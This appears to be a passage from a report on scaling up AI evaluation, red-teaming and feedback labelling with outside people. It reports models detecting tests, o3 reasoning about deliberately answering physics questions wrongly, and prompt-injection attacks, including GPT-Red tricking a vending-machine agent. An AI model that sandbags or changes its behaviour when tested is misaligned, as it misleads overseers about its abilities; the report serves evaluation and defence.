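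Anyone who has taken a statistics course can do these calculations in the first week. An evaluator who knows the tasks should decide which ones count as independent. The margin of error accounts only for chance in which tasks were included in the test, so a broken scorer can produce a wrong result with a small margin of error.

### Models that know the questions or suspect a test

A model may have seen the test during training. Mohl and colleagues give an example from CVE-Bench, a hacking test based on real security flaws. Claude Opus 4.6 needed a secret key to get into a program and wrote it from memory without looking for it. The key was public knowledge, and the human reviewer wasn't sure whether using it was cheating. A newcomer can search the web for a test's questions and answers, but only the model's developer can search the training data.

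Newcomers can also cause this problem by leaking questions. METR's guide tells task writers not to post task details online, to keep shared files private, and to turn off chat history if they use ChatGPT. A surge team should give volunteers the same rules before showing them any private questions.

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual or deliberately do worse. OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026). Small details can reveal a test. In AgentHarm, which tests whether models will carry out harmful requests, error messages showed the model a folder path containing the word "benchmark", and researchers noticed only later. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that it would be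 penalised for doing very well on physics questions, so it should deliberately answer some wrongly.

Newcomers can check a test for giveaways such as fake-looking names, files and error messages, and can search transcripts for words like "test" and "scenario". Dubois and colleagues supply a scanner that records whether a model seemed suspicious and whether it mentioned this only in its private reasoning, but they consider how best to detect suspicion an open question. A model can suspect a test without writing it down, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model suspected nothing. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, which is likely to make such searches less reliable. An experienced evaluator has to judge how far the suspicion weakens the result, perhaps by comparing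 how the model behaves in the test and in ordinary use.

### Tasks and comparison scores from outsiders

METR has paid outsiders both to write tasks and to attempt them. It offered task writers $300 for each hour a professional would need to complete the task, and had paid more than $100,000 by the time it stopped accepting new submissions in November 2024. Good programmers can therefore build usable tasks without working at a safety organisation, if someone gives them a specification and checks the result.

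METR pays people to attempt tasks so that it can compare AI models against their times. In its job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers*, METR offered $100 an hour plus bonuses and asked for at least 16 hours of work. Applicants didn't need formal qualifications, but had to do well on a paid sample task. For a task that took people four hours on average, anyone who succeeded would get an extra $200, and the fastest would get $400 more.

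*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. At $100 an hour, this work would cost about $250,000 before bonuses. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds. Contractors, who averaged about five years of relevant experience, made most of the 558 attempts at longer tasks, of which 286 succeeded. Some people failed because they lacked the expertise, but the pay scheme also contributed by rewarding contractors for guessing quickly or giving up and moving to an easier task.

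Contractors did much worse on work that depended on knowing METR's own code. Kwa and colleagues gave them several real problems from one of METR's internal projects, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, though both did it perfectly. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools. They also scored other people's solutions less consistently, with a correlation of 50% to 60%, against about 90% for the maintainers. The study used only a handful of problems, but the gap is large enough to suggest that newcomers in a surge should do self-contained tasks, while the people who built the testing system repair it.

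### Designing tests and deciding what results mean

People who can run a test well may not be able to design a good one. METR warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because its set has too few tasks that the strongest models can't do. Timing people on longer tasks is expensive, and METR had done so for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In 2026 it removed 15 tasks from the set and revised 53, often because the description was confusing, the model could cheat or the scoring was wrong. Newcomers can write and try out individual tasks, but experts need to decide which abilities the whole set should cover.

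A newcomer could run an evaluation and report the results, but someone responsible for the consequences has to decide whether to release the model. In the airline test, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had roughly equal scores, but customers could persuade GPT-4 Turbo to break the rules about four times as often. An airline might accept one model and reject the other, depending on how much rule-breaking it considers acceptable.

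### How much of the work AI agents do

AI agents can now write much of the code for an evaluation and take a first look at the results. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (May 2026) describes a system that gives coding agents instructions on how to build evaluations. Between 62.5% and 65% of its evaluations ran, and people had to debug the rest by hand. Access to current software documentation accounted for 45 percentage points of that success rate. Newer models probably do better.

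METR uses AI models and keyword searches to flag attempts in which a model may have cheated. Its staff also look for cases themselves, and several people check every flagged attempt before changing a score. At Inspect Evals, an AI agent checks whether each newly registered test runs, matches its description and is secure, and a human maintainer can overrule the agent. The maintainers encourage contributors to use coding agents, but require a person to review and test all the code before submitting it.

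A surge team with good agents may therefore need fewer people to write code and start runs, and more to check the agents' work. Inspect Evals has its agents keep a file of everything they aren't sure about. A newcomer could start by working through that file, settling the points the documentation answers and taking the rest to an experienced evaluator.

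## Red-teaming and risk assessment by outside specialists

Red-teamers look for dangers that established evaluations don't cover because nobody has thought of them yet. For example, testers of GPT-4o's voice features noticed that it sometimes imitated the user's voice, and OpenAI then built safeguards and a test for this. Many volunteers who can't program could do this work, because a doctor or a lawyer can question a model in ordinary language and recognise a bad answer. But they need staff to choose what to test, arrange access and deal with the findings.

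### The steps of a campaign

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI runs a campaign with outside testers. Staff first choose which areas to test, based on early results, past problems and expected uses of the model. For each area, they write down what could go wrong, who would be harmed and who or what would cause it. Then they look for testers who suit those areas. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and signs that the model might seek power. It needed different testers for the image generator DALL-E 3, where it was more concerned with misinformation and bias. Outsiders can add to the list later, but the first version has to come from people who know what the model can probably do.

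Next, staff choose which version of the model the testers will use. An early version without safeguards gives an idea of what the model could do for someone who got past them. However, it is harder to use, may not show the model's full abilities, and may take engineers extra work to provide. A later version lets testers check whether the model refuses dangerous requests and whether the filters around it work. Only the public product is certain to have the same protections users get, but once it has been released, any harm may already have begun. In a surge, volunteers could practise on public products from the first day while waiting for access to anything else.

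OpenAI's instructions to testers describe the model and its safeguards, list the most important risks, and explain how to use the testing software and record results. OpenAI often leaves testers free to explore when the aim is to discover new risks, but for known risks it may specify the topic, the kind of attacker to imagine and the format of the report. Programmers can test many requests automatically through a direct connection to the model, while the chat window encourages testers to behave like ordinary users.

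Testers usually record each request and answer, the type of problem, how serious it is and why they think so. A pharmacist who found a dangerous dose in an answer might write "medicine, high risk" and add that the dose could damage a child's liver. Without that explanation, an engineer reading the record might not see anything wrong with the answer.

Finally, staff turn the findings into tests. They decide whether each answer breaks an existing policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. This is expert-directed work because two reasonable people may disagree about what the model should have done. The rest is easier to delegate. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 produce many more requests like the ones testers had written. A second program then checked whether the system refused or safely reworded each one. This produced a fixed test that a new engineer can rerun on the next model.

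### What specialists notice

Specialists can start with very little training. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a one-day workshop at Microsoft Research with four Jewish, three Muslim and four Christian leaders. All eleven had used ChatGPT or a similar tool at least once, but none had worked on language models. After a short lecture on how these models work and how companies test them, the group discussed their hopes and fears and turned them into scenarios. They then tested GPT-5, first alone and later in three mixed-faith teams, and recorded the results in a spreadsheet. By the end of the day they had tried 738 prompts in 126 scenarios.

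Some of the faith leaders struggled at first to think of malicious requests. The researchers had suggested sorting users into harmless and malicious, but the leaders found it more natural to imagine people with mixed motives, such as a sincere believer in a crisis. They also drew on their own experience. One leader's congregation had suffered a shooting, which the leader linked partly to the building's prominence in search results.

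ChatGPT offered to pray for a priest but refused to pray for a rabbi on the same team. It apologised and agreed when users corrected it, even if the correction was wrong. One participant caught it presenting a heresy as Christian doctrine. The leaders also noticed that it kept the conversation going without suggesting that the user talk to a cleric or someone in their community. An engineer might have found the unequal treatment of the priest and the rabbi, but probably not the heresy.

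Lutz and Weyl then checked whether standard software would have caught such problems. They gave GPT-4o 671 prompts based on the workshop and scored its answers with Microsoft's filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. Only 89 answers, or 13%, scored above zero. Many of the prompts were ordinary questions about theology or history, so a low rate is partly desirable. Individual cases are stronger evidence that the filters miss problems. The filters did not flag a user who was borrowing as much as possible on credit cards because they believed the world was about to end, or one who heard Jesus's voice and rejected the suggestion of mental illness.

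The researchers therefore wrote four new scoring programs based on the leaders' concerns. Only 22.7% of answers directed the user to human help, according to one of the programs. The whole check cost less than $30. Lutz wrote the scoring rules and checked 30 results from each program by hand, so it isn't clear that the faith leaders would have scored the answers the same way. The researchers could have found out by spending another hour or two with them.

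People in other professions have made similar contributions. Ahmad and colleagues report that scientists helped OpenAI judge how well its o1 models could plan biology experiments and deal with laboratory safety. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which medical professionals found serious clinical risks that technical teams had missed.

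### Whether a novice could use the advice

If a model gives a tester dangerous advice about biology, its safeguards have failed, but the risk also depends on whether someone without training could use the advice. Specialists are needed to assess that.

A written test is the cheapest option. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used eight sets of questions and computer tasks to measure how much AI helps people who don't know biology. One set was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions about practical virology written by specialists. Ten people with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, did longer computer tasks, usually one each. A newcomer could recruit the participants and run the sessions, but only virologists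 can write the virology questions or say which answers are right.

Written tests may exaggerate the danger, because knowing what to do in a laboratory is different from doing it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes the largest and longest randomised trial so far of whether AI helps novices carry out complex biological work in a laboratory. Access to AI did not make them more likely to finish within the study period. It seemed to help them start and get further through the procedures, but this evidence comes from an exploratory analysis and is weaker than the main result. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. This fits what Collins found with lasers, since a video can show how to handle cells in a way that text can't.

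The trial was reassuring about models from mid-2025, but less so about later ones. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, examined the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only thing that held the novices back. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. The trial therefore doesn't show that novices' lack of tacit knowledge will protect the public whatever a model tells them.

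A new laboratory trial would be hard to organise, run and analyse within a 60-day wait. But in a week or two, a few biologists could probably give the new model the questions that novices asked in the old trial and mark its answers. Much better answers would be a warning sign, though they wouldn't show that a novice could finish the work.

### Experienced attackers

People who break into systems for a living are good at finding out whether a safeguard fails. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes one such exercise on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. Seven experts from a specialist company worked for 144 hours in total and cost about $20,000. They submitted 2,894 attacks, of which 386 worked on at least one model. That is about 20 attempts an hour and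 $52 for each success.

Few of the hundred volunteers could match that, although some of the security engineers might. Even experienced attackers may not know whether what they got out of the model is dangerous. Someone who persuades a model to answer a forbidden chemistry question may have obtained nonsense. It therefore makes sense to pair attackers with specialists. In this case, the attacker would get past the safeguards and a chemist would judge the answer, which would also help the attacker decide whether to keep trying.

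### Members of the public

Public exercises bring in people a company wouldn't think to hire. The best known took place in 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker conference. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, call it the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to then. Companies and researchers also run online competitions with prizes. These events can produce many attempts quickly, but Majumdar and colleagues warn against treating red-teaming as a contest to collect clever failures. A competitor has little reason to ask whether a real user would run into the problem, or whether the fault lies in the model or in the product around it.

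Some members of the public have experienced a kind of harm themselves. Kim and colleagues worked with 20 students and graduates of regional universities in South Korea, whom many Koreans regard as inferior to graduates of the leading universities in Seoul. The participants used the insults and slights they had experienced to find biased answers. An outsider might have missed some of these answers, because the prejudice often passes for a fair judgement of merit. In earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite, members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than other people did.

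Participants also reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, though many felt that they were protecting others. The researchers had warned applicants about the content, screened them for symptoms of trauma, and excluded seven people whose answers suggested a risk. Each session lasted two to two and a half hours and paid $38. A surge team that recruits in a hurry might be tempted to skip the screening, but it could lose the time it saved if volunteers became ill or left.

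A varied group of testers is also useful. The range of voices and accents among GPT-4o's testers helped OpenAI check whether the model worked equally well for different speakers. A large public group, or a group of volunteers who speak twenty languages between them, can do this better than a small team of experts.

### How the instructions change the result

The wording of testers' instructions affects what they find. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods, of which 38 relied on people and 190 on software. Some instructions told testers to make the AI behave badly, while others listed categories of harm and defined each one. Time limits ranged from half an hour to two weeks.

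The researchers then took the sets of instructions from five real exercises with human testers and had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For physical harm, the broadest version named only physical harm, the middle one named loss of life, and the most specific named a particular way of causing it. An AI attacker used each set to make 100 attacks on each of five models, or 22,500 in all. About 20,800 produced a usable result, which another AI model scored.

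The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Kind of harm | Broad brief | Middling brief | Very specific brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm to autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Overall, very broad and very specific briefs did better than moderately specific ones, but by only one or two percentage points. The advantage of very specific briefs came entirely from those about psychological harm. For the other two kinds of harm, attacks succeeded less often as the briefs became more detailed. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a narrow brief can leave the attacker too little room to search, and that naming a severe physical danger can trigger refusals in a well-protected model.

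Examples made a larger difference. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Attacks succeeded less often when the instructions defined harm (15.1%) than when they didn't (18.7%). These comparisons are less reliable than the ones in the table because the researchers didn't add or remove the examples and definitions themselves. They compared the five original sets of instructions with and without each feature, so other differences between the sets may explain part of the gap.

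The attackers were AI agents, so we can only infer that people would react the same way. The main results held when the researchers repeated the experiment with a stronger model as the attacker, but this doesn't show how people would behave. A virologist with a broad brief will probably start with viruses, whereas an AI agent will start with whatever its training makes likely. People may also be quicker to copy the examples they see and stop looking for anything else. In a surge, it would be reasonable to give volunteers a broad brief with two or three varied examples and put the definitions only on the form where they record their findings, to help them classify problems consistently without affecting the search as much.

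In the same study, moving to a different kind of harm typically changed the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as moving to a different model (1.31). Testers may therefore find few problems because their instructions had them look for other kinds of harm. Feffer and colleagues therefore recommend that reports include the instructions or, if these are too sensitive, at least describe them.

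### GPT-Red and the comparison with people

Results that OpenAI published in July 2026 seem to leave human attackers with little to do. OpenAI had trained a model, GPT-Red, to attack other models. According to the announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), the model found a successful prompt injection in 84% of the scenarios in a test, while people had succeeded in 13%.

The technical paper, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), describes how GPT-Red and several defending models trained against one another. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked, and the defenders earned one when they resisted and still finished their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. The training used about as much computing power as some of OpenAI's largest training runs of this type.

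Earlier OpenAI research found that automated attackers often repeated known attacks or invented new ones that didn't work. Wallace and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained an attacker against a single model, and got more varied attacks by training it against many. GPT-Red found a type of attack that was new to the researchers. So, at least in this kind of work, people can no longer count on originality alone to set them apart from automated attackers.

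The 84% and 13% figures cover only prompt injection attacks on GPT-5.1, when OpenAI's latest model was GPT-5.6. They don't measure whether a model gives bad medical advice or treats a rabbi differently from a priest. People and GPT-Red also worked under different conditions. The human attacks came from a competition in late 2025, and OpenAI later ran GPT-Red on its own copy of the scenarios. GPT-Red could try an attack on the target, see what happened and revise it.

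That ability to practise seems to explain part of the gap. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human entrants when it had to write a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could practise. Equal time and access would make the comparison fairer, but a difference of 71 percentage points is too large to dismiss. An ordinary model that matches competition entrants on its first try is also a serious rival to most volunteers.

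OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. After that, none of the attacks people had written for the 2025 competition worked on the new model, while GPT-Red still succeeded in slightly under 4% of its attempts. Old human attacks therefore lose their value quickly. The automatic scoring had counted one of the human attacks as a success, and a person had to check it to find the mistake.

People also chose what GPT-Red should attack. In one trial, researchers set it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. They gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals: cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, get the machine to order something worth over $100 and sell it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three on the real machine. Deciding which harms to test is easy for a vending machine and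 much harder for a model that people consult about illness or grief.

Wallace and colleagues say their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people in every respect, since people may think of situations or kinds of attack that it misses. OpenAI says it will continue to use human and outside red-teamers. It also keeps GPT-Red inside the company, so a government team or another developer would have to build its own attacker or use an ordinary model.

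### Which outside contributions keep their value

Making many attempts at a known kind of attack has lost more value than any other contribution. If a surge team has a good AI attacker, fifty volunteers trying prompt injections by hand will probably add little. A few experienced human attackers are still worth having, to look for kinds of weakness that nobody has told the AI to try and to check the successes it reports.

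Specialists who can judge a model's answers are in a much stronger position. Ahmad and colleagues expect testers to need more knowledge as models improve, because errors in sophisticated answers are harder to spot. This favours people with narrow, deep experience. A general biologist may have been able to catch an early model's mistakes, but catching a newer model's may take someone who has worked with the virus in question. AI models can help judge answers, but someone has to check their judgments, and checking those that depend on practical laboratory knowledge takes a specialist.

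People who can name a harm the safety team hasn't considered also remain useful, and they may need only a day. Once the faith leaders pointed out that ChatGPT rarely sent people to human help, a cheap program could check hundreds of answers for the same fault. The same division of work would suit teachers, social workers or farmers. The specialists say what counts as harm, engineers turn this into a test, and AI produces variations of it.

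Outside testers also make results easier to believe, because a company that tests its own model has a stake in the outcome. But Ahmad and colleagues point out that testers may learn methods that criminals could use, and that early access can give them an advantage in their own research or business. Vetting testers and agreeing on confidentiality terms takes time, which is a reason to do both before an emergency.

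Red-teaming helps only if someone acts on the findings. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with red-teamers. More than half had less than a year's experience, so relative newcomers already do this work professionally. The obstacles they described came largely from their organisations, which resisted the work or were slow to change. Some subtler risks came to light only after release. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that an organisation track each problem, rank it, fix it and check that the fix hasn't caused another one.

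That work can limit how many outsiders a campaign can use. At two minutes for each prompt and its answer, an employee would need about three working days to read the 738 prompts the faith leaders produced in one day. A hundred volunteers working at the faith leaders' rate would produce more than five weeks of reading in a day. An AI model could first sort the records and remove duplicates, but a campaign manager would still do better to invite ten well-chosen specialists and deal with everything they find.

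## Producing human feedback and labelled data quickly

Labelling can use many more people than red-teaming can, because each person works through a separate batch and a supervisor can check a sample instead of reading everything. It also suits a wait that begins after pretraining, because post-training uses the labels. Even when the task is only to choose the better of two answers, a week's work can produce thousands of labels too unreliable to use if the instructions are vague or the labellers are careless.

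### How a judgement becomes training data

InstructGPT, a group of OpenAI models from 2022, is an early and unusually well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors produced the data. They first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, such as a story about a wise frog in response to a request for one. OpenAI then trained its GPT-3 model on these answers, which covered about 13,000 requests.

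For each of about 33,000 requests, contractors then ranked four to nine answers from OpenAI's models from best to worst. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Pairs from the same ranking share answers, so they hold much less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

OpenAI used the pairs to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives each answer a score, r. The scores predict which of two answers, A or B, a person would prefer:

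probability of preferring A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted probability that a contractor prefers A is 73%, and if it scores two points more, 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the contractors' choices as well as possible. In the last step, the main model answered about 31,000 requests, the reward model scored the answers, and the training software adjusted the main model to earn higher scores. Nobody labelled those answers, so a mistake that contractors make consistently can affect far more answers than they read.

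The method worked well. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time.

A rubric is a scoring guide that lists what a good answer to a particular request should contain. For a question about chest pain, a doctor writing the rubric might award points for telling the user to call an ambulance and deduct points for suggesting indigestion tablets first. A person or an AI model can then score any new answer against the rubric, to test a model or to reward it during training.

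*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 about professionals who train AI, explains why rubrics became important. A computer can check whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to define good work. One of them, who goes by Katya, joined several hundred people writing requests, ideal answers and detailed criteria. Each task took several hours.

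A team can also collect several kinds of judgement at once. For *PrivacyAlign* (2026), labellers chose between two answers, marked whether each one leaked private information or left out something necessary, and explained their choice in writing. The explanations take longer, but they help a supervisor see why two labellers disagreed.

### Writing the guide and testing the labellers

Experienced staff have to write the labelling guide, because it sets out how the model should behave. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of training with human feedback, warns that unclear instructions can lead to poor or biased labels, and the model then learns the bias. OpenAI first asked its contractors to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how someone would use the answer. It then asked narrower questions, such as whether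 the answer contained violent content.

The guide also has to cover conflicts between aims, because a newcomer can follow a set priority but shouldn't have to choose one. The instructions for InstructGPT's final tests usually put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness. Labellers could make an exception for an answer that was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. When producing the training data, however, the contractors had put helpfulness first.

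A pilot will show where the guide is unclear. Five people could label the same 50 items in a little over three hours, at four minutes an item, and then discuss every item they disagreed on. Some of these will be hard cases, and others will show that the guide needs another example or a clearer rule.

The next step is to test applicants. OpenAI's researchers labelled a set of items themselves and looked for applicants who agreed with them about 75% of the time. They also had applicants answer sensitive requests and looked for an average mark of 6 out of 7. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used a quicker method, giving online workers three screening questions along with 15 real ones. One screening question asked how much a babysitter on $12 an hour earns in 50 minutes. Such questions catch people who aren't paying attention,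 but not those who paste every question into a chatbot.

Applicants who pass a screening test may still disagree with one another. OpenAI's screened contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, while an unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77.3% of the time. The screening was partly meant to find people who noticed sensitive content, and they may notice more to disagree about.

Once the main work starts, labellers need somewhere to ask questions. OpenAI used a shared chat room and amended the guide when it proved confusing. An experienced labeller can settle disputes and pass on any that the guide doesn't cover. A supervisor should also relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels. Relabelling 200 items takes about 13 hours. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the margin of error on the estimated error rate is about 4 percentage points. The team should record the guide's version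 number with each label, so that it can find the older labels that need checking when the guide changes.

### How many people it takes

Suppose a developer has 10,000 answers and wants three people to label each one, at four minutes a label:

10,000 × 3 × 4 minutes = 120,000 minutes = 2,000 hours

Eighty people could do 2,000 hours of labelling in a week if each labelled for 25 hours and spent the rest of a normal working week on training, questions and breaks. At $50 an hour, the labelling would cost $100,000. Writing a rubric takes much longer than labelling an example. If each rubric took three hours, 2,000 hours would produce fewer than 700.

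If the only choice is between "harmful" and "harmless", the developer could reduce the work without changing any majority decision. Two people could label every item and a third only those on which they differ, because a third label can't change the result when the first two agree. If the first two agree on 85% of the items, the third person labels 1,500, and the total falls from 2,000 hours to about 1,430.

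Majority votes remove many careless mistakes. If each labeller is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority of three is right about 97% of the time. But if the guide is wrong about something, all three will probably make the same mistake.

### Measuring agreement

An agreement rate of 85% sounds high, but two people can agree often by chance. Suppose each of them calls about 28% of the answers harmful. Even if they chose those answers at random, both would say "harmful" about 8% of the time and "harmless" about 52% of the time, so they would agree on 60% of the items. Cohen's kappa is a measure that allows for this:

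kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Perfect agreement would be 40 percentage points above chance. The labellers were 25 points above chance, which is 62.5% of that gap, or a kappa of 0.625. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Small changes in the raw figures can change kappa a lot. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) had three AI models sort medical scoring criteria into types. The models agreed 80% of the time, but they would have agreed 65% of the time by chance, so kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was only about 0.43. In trials of psychiatric diagnosis that the paper cites, values from 0.60 to 0.79 counted as very good, and the value for major depression was 0.28. A kappa of 0.625 is therefore respectable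 for a difficult judgement, but for a simple one, such as whether an answer is in French, it would suggest a serious problem with the guide or the labellers.

Kappa measures consistency, so it can be high even when all the labellers misread the guide in the same way. The supervisor's sample is a better check on whether the labels are right.

### Disagreement among doctors

HealthBench is OpenAI's 2025 test of how well AI models answer health questions. It contains 5,000 realistic conversations and 48,562 scoring criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. OpenAI built it with 262 physicians who between them had practised in 60 countries.

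Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 decisions by 186 of the physicians about whether an answer met a particular criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and differences in how strict they were explained very little of this. The physician's identity explained 2.4% of the variation in the decisions, the criterion explained 15.8%, and the other 81.8% depended on the individual case. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict, lenient or erratic physicians reduced disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

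Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds that doctors disagreed, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. A question about a child's fever, for example, is hard to judge without the child's age. Newcomers could look for such gaps before the doctors begin. This would remove only a small part of the disagreement, since missing information explained about 3% of the variation.

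OpenAI had similar results when it worked with clinicians on conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional dependence on AI. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, rated models' answers and gave advice over several months. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad responses, and used them to train and test the model.

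Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o, depending on the subject. Even these specialists agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. When experienced clinicians disagree about an answer, it may be better to keep their separate votes than to record the majority's view as fact.

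The conversations also had to be chosen carefully. OpenAI estimated that about 0.01% of ChatGPT messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random batch of 10,000 messages would contain about one such message, so 80 people could spend a week labelling the batch and learn almost nothing about how the model responds to these users.

### Labellers who use AI and answers that sound right

A labeller may secretly use a chatbot to do the work. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had seen answers they believed AI had written. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may be missing some cases. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

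The most common clues that workers had used AI were a style that resembled AI writing and unusually fast work, each of which 28 of the 44 researchers had noticed. Many had warned workers not to use AI, and some had disabled copying and pasting. Neither method is reliable, and accusing someone based on their prose style can be unfair. Six researchers had kept the suspected answers in their data without special treatment.

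Multiple-choice labels are harder to check for AI use because they contain no writing to examine. *Evaluating LLM-contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies peer prediction, which assesses each person's labels by comparing them with other people's. A simple agreement score could make the problem worse, because if all three labellers use the same chatbot, kappa rises and the majority vote is one AI model's opinion. A surge team could reduce the temptation to use AI by paying for time rather than for each item, and could allow open AI use on tasks that don't need an independent human opinion.

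Even honest labellers may choose the answer that sounds more confident when they can't tell whether an answer is correct. 凤凰网 reports that chatbots trained on people's ratings became very good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. Labellers may also prefer answers that flatter the user by agreeing with them. Extra labels don't help when most people share such a preference.

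OpenAI's contractors recorded an answer's overall quality and, separately, whether it contained invented facts. According to their guide, a good answer should also correct a false assumption in the question. Rules like these make labellers consider more than tone, but labellers still need enough time or knowledge to check the facts.

### Pay, conditions and distress

Poor working conditions also lead to bad labels. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States by a branch of the trade union and the advocacy group TechEquity. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Most (87%) said they regularly worked without adequate training. Of those with a time limit for each task,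 more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. A union's survey may attract dissatisfied workers, but rushed and untrained workers are a problem for the data even if the survey overstates their number.

Specialists can earn far more. On 4 December 2026, advertised rates for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour on one platform to $300 on another, according to AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*. Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, or roughly $130 each, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

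High pay doesn't make the work secure. Katya applied to Mercor after seeing an advertisement offering at least $45 an hour. Her project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor told everyone that it was over. When Mercor offered her another project, the introductory meeting was due to start in 45 minutes, on a Sunday evening. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. Someone who expects the work to end suddenly has a good reason to take on too much of it. A surge team could avoid this by guaranteeing a fixed number of paid hours, including training and waiting time.

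Safety data can be upsetting. Labellers may have to read about suicide, sexual abuse or torture for hours at a time, and only 23% of the workers in the union's survey had health insurance from their employer. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational companies should protect data workers around the world and answer for their wellbeing. For a surge, that would mean telling applicants what they will see and screening them as carefully as red-teamers are screened. Labellers should be able to skip an item without losing pay, and their batches should mix ordinary material with the harmful material. The team should arrange counselling before the first batch, since someone in distress can't wait two weeks while the team signs a contract with a clinic.

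### How much of the labelling AI now does

AI models can now do much of the general labelling. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) cites research in which models trained on AI preferences performed about as well as those trained on human preferences at summarising text and at helpful and harmless conversation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used an AI model to score every answer for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction-following. The researchers did this to reduce the cost of their experiments and did not aim to replace human judgement completely.

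The *Auditing* paper cites research that found AI judges favour longer answers and their own outputs, and that the order of the answers can affect their choice. Some AI judges of harmfulness did little better than chance when red-teaming produced unfamiliar kinds of material. A surge would probably produce a lot of such material, so someone should compare the AI's labels with people's on the new cases before relying on the AI's.

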